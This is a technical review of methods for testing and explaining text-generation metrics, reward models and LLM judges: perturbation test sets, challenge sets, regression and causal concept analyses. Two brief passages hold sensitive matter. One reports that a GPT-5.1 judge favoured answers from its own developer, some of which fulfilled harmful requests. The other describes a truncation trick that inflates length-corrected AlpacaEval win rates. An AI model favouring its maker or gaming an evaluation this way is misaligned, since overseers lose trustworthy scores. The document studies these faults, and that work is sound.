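The researcher also has to know in advance how each edit should affect the score. The score should fall after a damaging edit, such as an added negation, and stay the same after a harmless one, such as writing "two" for "2". A metric that penalises every change would pass a test with only damaging edits, so a good test set needs both kinds.

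### Perturbation checklists

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 metrics by making controlled changes to text. They cover six tasks: translation, summarisation, dialogue, question generation, image captioning and turning structured data into text.

Sai and colleagues started from the problem that a single score is hard to act on. A developer can't tell from a low score whether a chatbot's reply was ungrammatical, irrelevant or dull. Their study covers 18 criteria that people use to rate generated text, and for most tasks the ratings on different criteria correlate only weakly or moderately. Translation is an exception, where earlier work found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy. When Sai and colleagues compared the metrics with human ratings on each criterion, 228 of 271 correlations were below 0.3 and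 only two were above 0.5.

A low correlation doesn't show which errors a metric misses. Sai and colleagues therefore wrote 34 templates for altering human-written texts, most of them aimed at a single criterion. One template turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday", which damages adequacy. Another scrambles the word order, which damages fluency. A few templates make harmless changes by swapping in synonyms or contractions.

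To find out how much each edit matters, Sai and colleagues asked 15 computer science graduates with a background in NLP to give each template a penalty from 0 (no difference) to 10 (a drastic change). The annotators agreed well. When they were split at random into two groups, the groups' average penalties had a rank correlation of 0.79.

They then compared the change in the human score h with the change in the metric's score f:

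s = (h(altered) − h(original)) − (f(altered) − f(original))

Suppose that adding a negation lowers the annotators' score by 0.6 and the metric's score by 0.05. Then s = −0.6 − (−0.05) = −0.55, and the negative sign means that the metric underreacts. If a contraction leaves the annotators' score unchanged but lowers the metric's score by 0.2, s is +0.2 and the metric overreacts. A value near 0 means that this kind of edit changes both scores by about the same amount.

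The annotators rated templates, so h is a single average for each kind of edit. Adding "not" to a five-word sentence reverses its meaning, while adding it to a minor clause in a long sentence may do little harm, but the formula uses the same expected drop for both. s is therefore more reliable when averaged over many sentences than when computed for one.

### Why the scales have to match

The subtraction only makes sense if both scores use the same scale. The annotators' penalties ran from 0 to 10, and some metrics have no fixed range, so Sai and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1.

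Even then, a metric may use only a small part of its range. Suppose the metric in the example scores almost every text between 0.85 and 0.95, so that its drop of 0.05 is half of the range it uses. If that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the drop becomes 0.5 and s becomes −0.1, a mild underreaction instead of a severe one. BERTScore has a similarly narrow range, so a small drop in its raw score may matter more than it seems to.

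Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, got around this by measuring each drop against the worst case for the same metric. They divide the drop after an edit by the drop after deleting the whole translation:

z = (score of original − score of altered text) / (score of original − score of empty text)

If the original scores 0.95, the negated version 0.90 and an empty text 0.85, z is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. A weakness of the ratio is that it relies on the metric giving an empty text a low score. If the empty text scored 0.94, z would be 5. Karpinska and colleagues checked that their metrics reliably separated empty texts from real translations, and they call the ratio a rough estimate.

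### What the checklists found

BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings in tests by Sai and colleagues. BLEURT is a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference, and MoverScore matches word embeddings as BERTScore does. On translations, all three scores fell far too little in response to added negations, antonyms, and changed names and numbers. A metric with these faults can still correlate well with human ratings on ordinary translations, because few of them reverse the meaning of the source.

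The metrics also had different weaknesses. BLEURT and MoverScore reacted to scrambled word order much as people did, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore and MoverScore correctly tolerated numbers written out as words, but BLEURT handled them less well. BERTScore's scores also stayed high when it compared one correct reference with another.

Metrics built for a single task missed faults that researchers working on that task already knew about. No dialogue metric's score changed as it should have when the template reply "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" replaced a chatbot's answer, and most summarisation metrics' scores hardly changed when sentences were reordered.

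### DEMETR: original against damaged text

Karpinska and colleagues criticised the checklists because the translation tests cover only Chinese to English, many of the edits change more than one thing, and no one checked the software-altered sentences by hand.

DEMETR has 31,000 examples of translation into English from ten languages. Each example contains a source sentence, a human reference, a machine translation and a copy of that machine translation damaged by a single edit. There are 35 kinds of edit, ranging in severity from minor (a missing full stop) to critical (a wrong number or a missing subject). People wrote or checked most of the edits.

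For each pair, a metric passes if it scores the original above the damaged copy, and a tie counts as a failure. PRISM was the most accurate of the 14 metrics, passing 98.9 percent of the time. It scores a translation by how probable it is as a paraphrase of the reference. BERTScore and BLEURT both passed 98.1 percent of the time, and BLEU passed 78.7 percent.

COMET-QE, a version of COMET that works without a reference, was the weakest neural metric at 85.2 percent. It did no better than chance when the damaged text was a translation of a different sentence. It also scored translations higher without their final punctuation in 88 percent of cases, which PRISM's reference-free version never did.

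BERTScore's 98.1 percent on DEMETR is consistent with Sai and colleagues' finding that it is far too insensitive to several of the same errors, because DEMETR only requires the score to move in the right direction. A metric whose score drops by 0.05 after a negation passes, even if human ratings would drop by 0.6.

The ratio z measures the size of the drop, and the metrics look worse by this measure. BERTScore had a z of 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for writing the whole sentence in lower case. A narrow range can't explain this difference, because both values come from the same metric. Across the neural metrics, z was at most 0.07 for a wrong number and between 0.086 and 0.72 for repeating a word four times. These metrics usually give a translation a lower score when a number is wrong, but the score drops less than it does for an obvious slip that would mislead nobody.

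### Chen and Eger: reworded against damaged text

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) uses a test in which the correct text also differs from the reference. A good metric should score a paraphrase of the reference higher than a damaged copy of it. In one example, the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase replaces "economies" with "markets", and the damaged copy replaces "will" with "won't". The test uses 12 kinds of damage, nine to the meaning and three to the fluency.

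A simple metric shows why this is harder. Suppose it scores a translation by the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, "Die Dinge wurden kompliziert".

| Text | Meaning | Words found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Die Dinge wurden schwierig | Things became difficult | 3 of 4 |
| Die Dinge wurden nicht schwierig | Things did not become difficult | 3 of 5 |
| Die Dinge wurden nicht kompliziert | Things did not become complicated | 4 of 5 |

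DEMETR compares the metric's scores for the first and second rows. The correct translation scores higher, 0.75 to 0.6, because the added "nicht" isn't in the reference. Chen and Eger compare the first and third rows, and the wrong translation scores higher, 0.8 to 0.75. The metric doesn't account for negation in either case. It passes DEMETR's test because damaging a translation usually also makes it less similar to the reference. Chen and Eger make the wrong translation more similar to the reference than the correct one, so a metric that measures only similarity fails their test.

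The difference in accuracy is large:

| Metric | Original against damaged text (DEMETR) | Reworded against damaged text (Chen and Eger) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 65.3% |
| COMET | 94.8% | 67.4% |
| BLEURT | 98.1% | 74.8% |

The two studies used different sentences and partly different kinds of damage, so the gaps are approximate. But BLEU fell well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, as expected of a metric that rewards shared words. The standard metrics did worst on wrong names, numbers and pronouns. COMET and BLEURT were much better at detecting omissions, additions and scrambled words.

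The harder test is also less specific, because a metric can fail it by penalising the negation too little or the rewording too much. To find out which, a developer would need to score the reference, the paraphrase and the damaged copy separately. The test also relies on correct paraphrases. Some of Chen and Eger's come from sentence pairs that people had labelled as equivalent, but others come from translating a sentence into German and back, which can introduce errors.

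Chen and Eger also used their results to improve metrics. They suspected that similarity was the wrong basis for a metric and turned to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another. "Emerging economies won't remain weak" doesn't follow from the reference, however similar the words are. Two such models, used as metrics, chose the right text about 85 and 87 percent of the time, and 92 percent when the damage affected meaning. Their accuracy was close to chance on fluency errors, and they agreed less with human ratings of ordinary translations than BERTScore did.

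Mixing the two kinds of metric worked better. Giving inference a weight of 0.2 raised MoverScore's accuracy on the tests from 48 to 66 percent and its correlation with human ratings from 0.57 to 0.61. The gain in correlation is stronger evidence that the mixture improves the metric, since a metric adjusted to pass a test can be expected to pass it. BLEURT also became more accurate on the tests, but it agreed slightly less with human ratings.

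### Searching for weaknesses automatically

Writing templates takes work and depends on someone's idea of what might go wrong. Adversarial attack programs search for damaging edits automatically. In 2022, Leiter and colleagues used existing programs to look for small changes to a translation that would move its metric score into a different band. They concluded that current attack techniques are unsuitable for automatically finding the limitations of good metrics, because the attacks don't preserve the meaning of the text.

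The programs came from work on classifiers, where a change of meaning often leaves the correct label unchanged. If an attack on a review classifier turns "The acting was wonderful" into "The music was wonderful", the review is still positive, so a classifier that now labels it negative has made a mistake. For a translation metric, the correct score depends on the whole meaning, so an attack has to preserve the meaning to keep the correct score the same. If the source sentence is about acting, "The music was wonderful" is a bad translation and deserves a lower score.

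A large drop in score after an attack therefore proves little until someone checks the edit. If the edit changed the meaning, the attack program may have counted a correct drop in score as a successful attack. Templates avoid this problem because their designers decide beforehand whether an edit should make the text worse, but they require the manual work that the attacks were meant to avoid.

### Challenge sets at WMT

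WMT spreads the work of thinking up possible faults in metrics by collecting challenge sets from many teams, known as "breakers". A challenge set is a collection of examples that the breakers expect metrics to score incorrectly. The developers of the competing metrics score the examples, and each team of breakers analyses the results for its own set. Lavie and colleagues describe four sets from 2025, including GAMBIT+, which tests for gender bias by comparing masculine and feminine versions of the same translation.

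CoDrift has 3,326 items in three language pairs. Its translations begin faithfully and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. This fault matters more now that language models do much of the translating. The designers varied the length of the added text and how close it stayed to the topic. The trained metrics CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores.

SSA-MTE has human ratings but no planted errors. It contains almost 12,800 ratings of translations in 11 language pairs, most of which include an African language. Most metrics had correlations with these ratings below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa the figure was around 0.1. This is a serious failing, but without planted errors the dataset can't show which errors the metrics miss.

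*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tests unusual cases and shows how metrics based on large language models behave. One such metric, mr7.2.1, is an LLM judge that prompts Google's Gemma 3. UvA-MT uses the same family of models but takes the probability of the translation as its score.

In one test of Japanese-to-Chinese translation, the metrics scored one version entirely in English and another that mixed English and Chinese. Knowles and colleagues don't say how high the mixed text should score, but they find it surprising if a text with no Chinese scores higher. Another test compared American and British spellings of the same English sentence, which a metric has no good reason to score differently.

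| Metric | All-English text scored higher (of 18) | American higher / equal / British higher (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| mr7.2.1 | 0 | 2 / 11 / 7 |
| UvA-MT | 17 | not tested |
| CometKiwi | 17 | 9 / 2 / 9 |
| MetricX-25 | 16 | not tested |
| Polycand-2 | 1 | 16 / 0 / 4 |

Polycand-2 is a version of COMET that also takes other translations of the same sentence into account. The LLM judge did best on the language test. It also gave equal scores most often on the spelling test, though it scored nine of the 20 pairs unequally. Specifying British or American English in the task made no difference to any metric.

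Empty texts caused more trouble. mr7.2.1 correctly gave all 40 texts its lowest score when only the source was empty, but when only the translation was empty, it gave some of the longer items scores in the top half of its range. UvA-MT gave empty translations very low scores. But when Knowles and colleagues tested it on almost pure nonsense, produced by a translation system early in training, it scored this about as high as the output of the good systems in the competition.

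These tests are small, and Knowles and colleagues warn against broad conclusions from the language and spelling results. But 17 of 18 cases went the same way, so the language result is unlikely to be due to chance for those sentences. The results also matter for DEMETR's ratio, because z would be meaningless for a metric that gives empty translations high scores. Anyone applying the ratio to an LLM judge has to check for this first.

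For 2026, WMT invited challenge sets for all three of its evaluation tasks: marking errors, predicting scores and detecting translations without errors. The new detection task suits harmless edits particularly well. If a system accepts a correct translation but reports an error in an equally correct paraphrase, it has raised a false alarm that an ordinary test set might not reveal. WMT allowed each team up to a million tokens and several translations per source sentence, so a team could submit an original, a paraphrase and a damaged copy together.

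### Explanation or robustness check

Researchers disagree about whether such a test explains a metric. In their 2024 survey, Leiter et al. count it as an explanation because the result helps people understand how the metric behaves. Sai et al. and Karpinska et al. also present their tests as explaining metrics. Chen and Eger present theirs as a robustness check, but add that such checks are related to explainability because they help people understand a metric's limits.

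According to Leiter and colleagues, Sharma and co-authors take the opposing view that explainability, robustness and fairness are separate properties. A good reason to separate them is that two metrics can fail the same test for different reasons. Both may ignore negation, one because "not" barely changes its sentence vectors and the other because its training data contained few negated translations. The developers would need different repairs, and an explanation in the stricter sense would show them which to try.

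Whether a robustness test explains a metric depends on how detailed the result is. Leiter and colleagues note that a test can return a single number, such as the fewest edits needed to break a metric, or separate results for each property. A pass rate of 85 percent measures the metric's quality, whereas a finding that the metric lowers its score by 0.05 when a negation reverses the meaning describes cause and effect. A developer can rely on that finding because it comes from the metric's own output. It can reasonably be called an explanation of the metric's behaviour, but not of what happens inside the metric.

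### Only the errors someone planted

A perturbation test finds only the faults someone thought to test for, so a metric that passes all 35 of DEMETR's tests may still miss other kinds of error. DEMETR also covers only single sentences translated into English, mostly from news and informational texts. It doesn't test whether a metric detects a pronoun that refers to the wrong person two sentences earlier, or how the metric handles errors in German.

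The empty-text tests came about by chance. Knowles and colleagues recount that their first challenge set, in 2023, was about low-quality translations. That year, some of the translation systems in the competition happened to return empty texts, and some metrics gave these surprisingly high scores. Empty texts became a separate test only after that.

The verb in "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" would go undetected in the same way. DEMETR tests for antonyms, wrong tenses and words that are too general, but not for false friends, words that look alike in two languages but mean different things. Chen and Eger come closer by replacing verbs with random other verbs. But a random verb usually makes a sentence absurd, while *bekamen* looks almost right, so a metric could catch every random verb and still miss it.

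## Regression and concept effects: which properties drive a score

Regression works with unedited translations, so it doesn't need a new set of edited texts for every property, as a perturbation test does. A researcher measures several properties of each translation and estimates how much each contributes to the metric's score. The fitted regression is a linear surrogate for the metric over a whole dataset, whereas LIME fits one to altered copies of a single sentence. But regression only describes how properties and scores vary together, and a property can vary with the score without affecting it.

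### Four properties and a weighted sum

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, fitted the same equation to each metric they studied:

score = α·SEM + β·SYN + γ·LEX + δ·MOR + ε

The four terms measure how similar the translation is to the reference in meaning, sentence structure, vocabulary and word forms, and ε is what they leave unexplained. If the metric does quality estimation, the terms compare the translation with the source instead.

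- SEM is a human rating of how well the translation expresses the meaning of the reference.
- SYN compares the two sentences' dependency trees, which record how the words depend on each other, and ignores the words themselves. It counts the edits that turn one tree into the other, divides by the combined length of the sentences and subtracts the result from 1. If removing two words from a six-word sentence gives the tree of a four-word one, SYN is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.
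- LEX is BLEU calculated on single words. "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" shares three of its four words with the reference, so it would get about 0.75. For texts in two languages, Kaster and colleagues first put the non-English one through Google Translate.
- MOR is the similarity between the sentences' average word vectors, adjusted so that words with the same grammatical tags lie closer together. Kaster and colleagues concede that these vectors still capture more than word forms.

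They standardize each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.6 then means that if a property is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same, the predicted score is 0.6 standard deviations higher. R² again measures how well the weighted sum fits.

The table shows some of the results for WMT data from 2015 to 2017. SBERT and LaBSE turn each sentence into a single vector and compare the vectors. The last two rows are for quality estimation, where Kaster and colleagues left out word forms because Chinese and English share too few.

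| Metric | Meaning | Structure | Shared words | Word forms | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| LaBSE | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| SBERT | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| XMoverScore, Chinese–English | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.40 | – | 0.39 |
| LaBSE, Chinese–English | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |

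Across all nine reference-based metrics, R² ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 and the coefficient for shared words from 0.22 to 0.64. (The paper's text gives lower ends of 0.43 and 0.24, which exclude SBERT.) For the five Chinese–English metrics, R² was only 0.30 to 0.39.

BERTScore's developers wanted to avoid relying on exact word matches, yet its coefficient for shared words is more than twice its coefficient for meaning. BLEURT depends more on meaning, but its 0.48 may come partly from its training on similar WMT ratings. Kaster and colleagues suspected the same problem with another metric, whose R² reached 0.91 on a dataset it had been trained on.

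Several coefficients changed a lot on that second dataset, which consists of pairs of simple English sentences in the style of "a girl is playing a guitar". The coefficient for meaning rose from 0.19 to 0.55 for LASER, another sentence-vector model, and fell from 0.27 to 0.12 for BERTScore. The results of this method apply only to texts like those in the dataset, although surveys call the method global.

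### Poor fit and overlapping properties

An R² of 0.39 means the weighted sum leaves 61 percent of the variation in XMoverScore's scores unexplained. Either an important property is missing from the equation, or the relationship isn't a straight line.

Multilingual models often give a sentence and its correct translation rather different vectors, which could lower the score of a good translation. To measure this, Kaster and colleagues used each metric to score the source sentence paired with its Google translation, and added that score to the regression as a fifth term. For XMoverScore, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.68. Some of this gain may be automatic, since the new term is the metric's own score for a similar pair of sentences.

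The other coefficients also changed, although the metric and the translations stayed the same. The coefficient for shared words fell from 0.40 to 0.18, the one for meaning fell from 0.37 to 0.18, and the one for structure rose from −0.08 to 0.10. A coefficient therefore depends on which other properties are in the equation, and a low R² suggests that something may be missing from it.

Even a good fit can mislead if the properties are correlated with each other. Suppose the equation has just two terms, meaning and shared words. With standardised variables, the coefficient for meaning is

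(r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the score's correlation with meaning, r₂ its correlation with shared words, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two properties. Let r₁ be 0.6 and r₂ be 0.7.

| Correlation between the properties | Coefficient for meaning | Coefficient for shared words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the metric seems almost insensitive to meaning, although its scores correlate with meaning at 0.6. The coefficients are also unstable. If r₁ were 0.65 instead of 0.6, the coefficient for meaning would more than double, to 0.25. A change of 0.05 in r₁ could arise by chance in a sample as small as the 560 Chinese–English pairs.

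Good translations tend to share more words with the reference, so meaning and word overlap are probably correlated in the real data, but Kaster and colleagues don't report how strongly. Errors in the human ratings add to the problem, because shared words can carry information about meaning that an unreliable rating misses. When they do, the regression attributes some of the effect of meaning to shared words.

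### Reworded and word-swapped sentences

Kaster and colleagues therefore also tested the dependence on shared words directly. They used each metric to compare an original sentence with a paraphrase in different words, and with a wrong version in almost the same words. Chen and Eger later used a similar design. One original was "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California". In the paraphrase, the teenager is injured "while diving for lobsters", and the wrong version changes "lobster dive" to "dive lobster".

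In the larger set, with 1,452 originals, software made the wrong versions by shuffling the nouns. Their average word overlap with the originals was 0.99, compared with 0.49 for the paraphrases, and the metrics clearly scored them higher. In a smaller set of 100, the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the originals (0.84, against 0.94 for the wrong versions), and the metrics tended to score the paraphrases higher. MoverScore and BERTScore were more biased towards the wrong versions than SBERT was, as their coefficients would suggest.

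This is better evidence than the coefficients alone, although rewording a sentence changes its structure as well as its words.

Because the metrics seemed to rely on different properties, Kaster and colleagues also used the regression to improve them, by averaging the scores of metrics with different coefficients. Averaged over seven language pairs, BERTScore combined with a multilingual SBERT had an 8 percent higher correlation with human ratings than the better of the two alone. Combining XMoverScore with the same SBERT raised the correlation by 13 percent, while combining that SBERT with LaBSE, which has similar coefficients, lowered it by 3 percent. The coefficients indicated which combinations to try, though a developer could also have found them by trial and error.

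### Length and style

The same tool can expose a bias in an LLM judge and then remove it. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when researchers told it to be concise and 64.3 percent when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

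Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(chatbot preferred) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ·tanh(length difference / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ ]

The first term is the difference in general strength between the chatbot and the baseline. The second is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and tanh makes each extra word count for less as the gap grows. The third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The corrected win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and recalculating the probabilities.

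Suppose a chatbot is exactly as strong as the baseline, φ is 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a win rate of 68 percent. Without that term, the win rate is 50 percent.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to 41.9–51.6 percent. The ranking of 38 models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07).

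The correction also gave developers a new way to cheat. If a chatbot cuts its answers to a few characters except where it clearly beats the baseline, the regression attributes its losses to length. With this trick, the correction raised a win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

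*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applies the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena. The usual Arena ranking comes from a logistic regression that gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. *Does style matter?* adds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages as predictors. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

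| Properties in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression leaves out length, lists seem over three times as important, because longer answers tend to have more lists. With all four properties included, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label tone. With these additions, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

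A corrected ranking is not necessarily a ranking by substance. LMSYS points out that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so removing the effect of length may also remove credit that a model has earned. Dubois and colleagues validated the AlpacaEval correction against Arena votes, but Arena voters favour long answers too. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the corrected judge ranks models much as these voters do, not that it ranks them by quality alone.

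In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) built a large benchmark to test whether LLM judges' preferences translate into progress on more concrete measures of alignment. They report no correlation. If a judge's preferences are that far from what users care about, correcting its scores for length won't be enough.

These studies show that the same regression can serve both diagnosis and bias detection. The coefficient for shared words reveals a fault in BERTScore, and the coefficient for length reveals a bias in the AlpacaEval judge. Whether the result counts as diagnosis or bias detection depends on whether the property ought to affect the score. Leiter and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that regression could detect social bias if a bias measure were added. The length and style regressions do the equivalent for other biases, though an analyst still has to think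 of each property before testing it.

### Finding properties automatically

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used software to identify the properties. They collected 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in each pair. They converted the answers to vectors and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each vector with a few features from a fixed list, to learn 32 features of these differences.

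GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from five strong examples, and a smaller model checked the description on 100 others. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed. A logistic regression on the features then estimated how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning.

All three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while human voters slightly preferred answers that were flexible and open to uncertainty. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, that answer was the one that fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request.

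The readable features predicted the judges' choices only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had a description that passed. The named properties therefore leave much of the judges' preferences unexplained, as with a low R², and including a missing property could change the coefficients of the others.

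### BARTScore's directions

Some metrics have named properties built in. BARTScore computes the probability of one text given another, which it can do in several directions, and *BARTScore* (2021) names each direction.

| Name | Calculation | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Translation or summary given the source | How likely the source is to lead to this text |
| Precision | Translation or summary given the reference | How likely the reference is to lead to this text |
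| Recall | Reference given the translation or summary | How much of the reference's content the text covers |
| F-score | Average of precision and recall | Overall agreement in meaning |

If the reference is "Things became complicated and expensive" and a translation stops after "complicated", its precision can still be high. Its recall should be lower, because nothing in the translation makes "and expensive" likely. A user who sees both scores can guess that something is missing. According to *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022), translation tests use the F-score, while most summarisation tests use faithfulness.

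Because the F-score is the average of precision and recall, the two account for it exactly. But the names "precision" and "recall" are the developers' interpretation. A correct but rare word also lowers a text's probability, so low precision doesn't necessarily mean that the translation added something. Testing the interpretation would require adding or removing content and checking which number changes.

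### Why a coefficient isn't a causal effect

Developers usually want to know how changing one property would affect the score if everything else stayed the same. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains how comparing averages can give the wrong answer. It studies reward models, which score chatbot answers during training and are therefore a kind of evaluation metric.

In their example, negative texts happen to contain more typos than positive ones. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.1 for typos and ignores tone. If half the negative texts and a tenth of the positive ones have typos, the positive texts score 0.04 higher on average. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the model rewards a positive tone. Adding typos to the regression would correct this, but only if the analyst thought of typos. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

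Including a property can also be a mistake. If gender affects a job applicant's education, and education affects the score, a regression with both terms compares men and women with the same education. The coefficient for gender may then be zero even though changing an applicant's gender would change their expected score. Whether to include education depends on whether the question is about the direct effect of gender or its total effect. Dubois and colleagues faced the same choice with length, and deliberately controlled for it to remove one way a model influences the judge.

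The alternative is to change the text. An LLM can rewrite a positive answer as a negative one, but it tends to make other changes too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to the opposite tone and then back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

Suppose a different reward model gives 0.8 for a clean negative answer, adds 0.1 for a positive tone and takes off 0.1 for typos.

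| Text | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 0.8 |
| First rewrite | Negative | No | 0.8 |
| Second rewrite | Positive | No | 0.9 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that tone has no effect, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.1, because neither has typos. Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of tone. If the LLM made its negative rewrites sloppier than its positive ones, the errors wouldn't cancel out.

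### Checking concept effects against edited texts

Researchers can also use edited texts to test explanation methods. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise.

For example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter might be edited to complain about the lobster as well. The edits and the originals together came to 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and the majority agreed with the intended change 99 percent of the time.

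The true effect of an edit on a sentiment classifier is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between the estimate and the true effect.

One of the methods, S-Learner, is a regression surrogate that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and takes the difference between the two predictions. It was among the better methods, but a very simple baseline did best overall. This baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. Only S-Learner and a method that removes a concept from the model's internal vectors matched the best result on any of the three distance measures. TCAV, which relies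 on gradients and concept directions, did worse.

These conditions favoured regression, since four known aspects account for much of a restaurant review's rating. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) made the task harder. It defines explicit causal models, each with at least eight concepts, for screening CVs, detecting diseases and predicting workplace violence. A change to one concept passes through the causal model to any concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text with the same author persona and template as before.

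The table gives averages over five models and three datasets, except for the last method, which was tested on only one dataset. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. Ignoring ties, random ranking would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a model trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
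| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find a similar text, using general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have an LLM write the changed text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal vectors | 0.65 | 0.46 |

In earlier work on the restaurant reviews, texts written by an LLM gave better estimates than similar texts found in the data, but here they gave worse ones. Toker and colleagues suggest that LLMs are good at imitating how a person edits a short review, which scores well on the older benchmark, but don't update everything that depends on the change. The best method for estimating an effect therefore depends partly on what counts as changing only one concept. Toker and colleagues didn't include a regression surrogate, so S-Learner's good result still needs testing on more complicated data.

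Both benchmarks cover explanations of classifiers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) explains reward models and tests each explanation in two directions. An explainer model takes two answers and lists behaviours that the reward model may be rewarding. An LLM then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

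GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35 to 38 percent of the time. Smaller explainers that He and colleagues trained on the test results passed 38 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the explainer and the reward model. The explainer with the highest pass rate, 48 percent, also predicted preferences with 92 percent accuracy. Explanations can thus predict well which answer a reward model prefers even when about half of the behaviours they name fail at least one test.

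Each test uses a single rewrite, so the side effects that Reber and colleagues describe could matter here. If the LLM also polishes the text, adding a behaviour will seem to work more often and removing it less often. Consistent with this, eight of the nine trained explainers passed the addition test more often than the removal test. Requiring explainers to pass both tests gives some protection against this bias.

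He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They picked behaviours that had little to do with quality, inserted them into answers that people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the better answers. This made the models less susceptible to such behaviours and largely preserved their general accuracy.

### Summarising a judge's policy as rules

A list of rules can express combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as a property that matters only in a certain context. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract such rules from LLM judges that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains one verdict:

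1. An LLM proposes concepts in favour of each possible verdict.
2. LIME finds the words that contributed most to each verdict.
3. Another LLM discards any concept that these words don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form an explanation with a "because" part and a "despite" part.

For instance, a judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. According to CLoVE's explanation, the judge chose this label because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry. The "despite" clause shows a developer which exception the judge failed to make.

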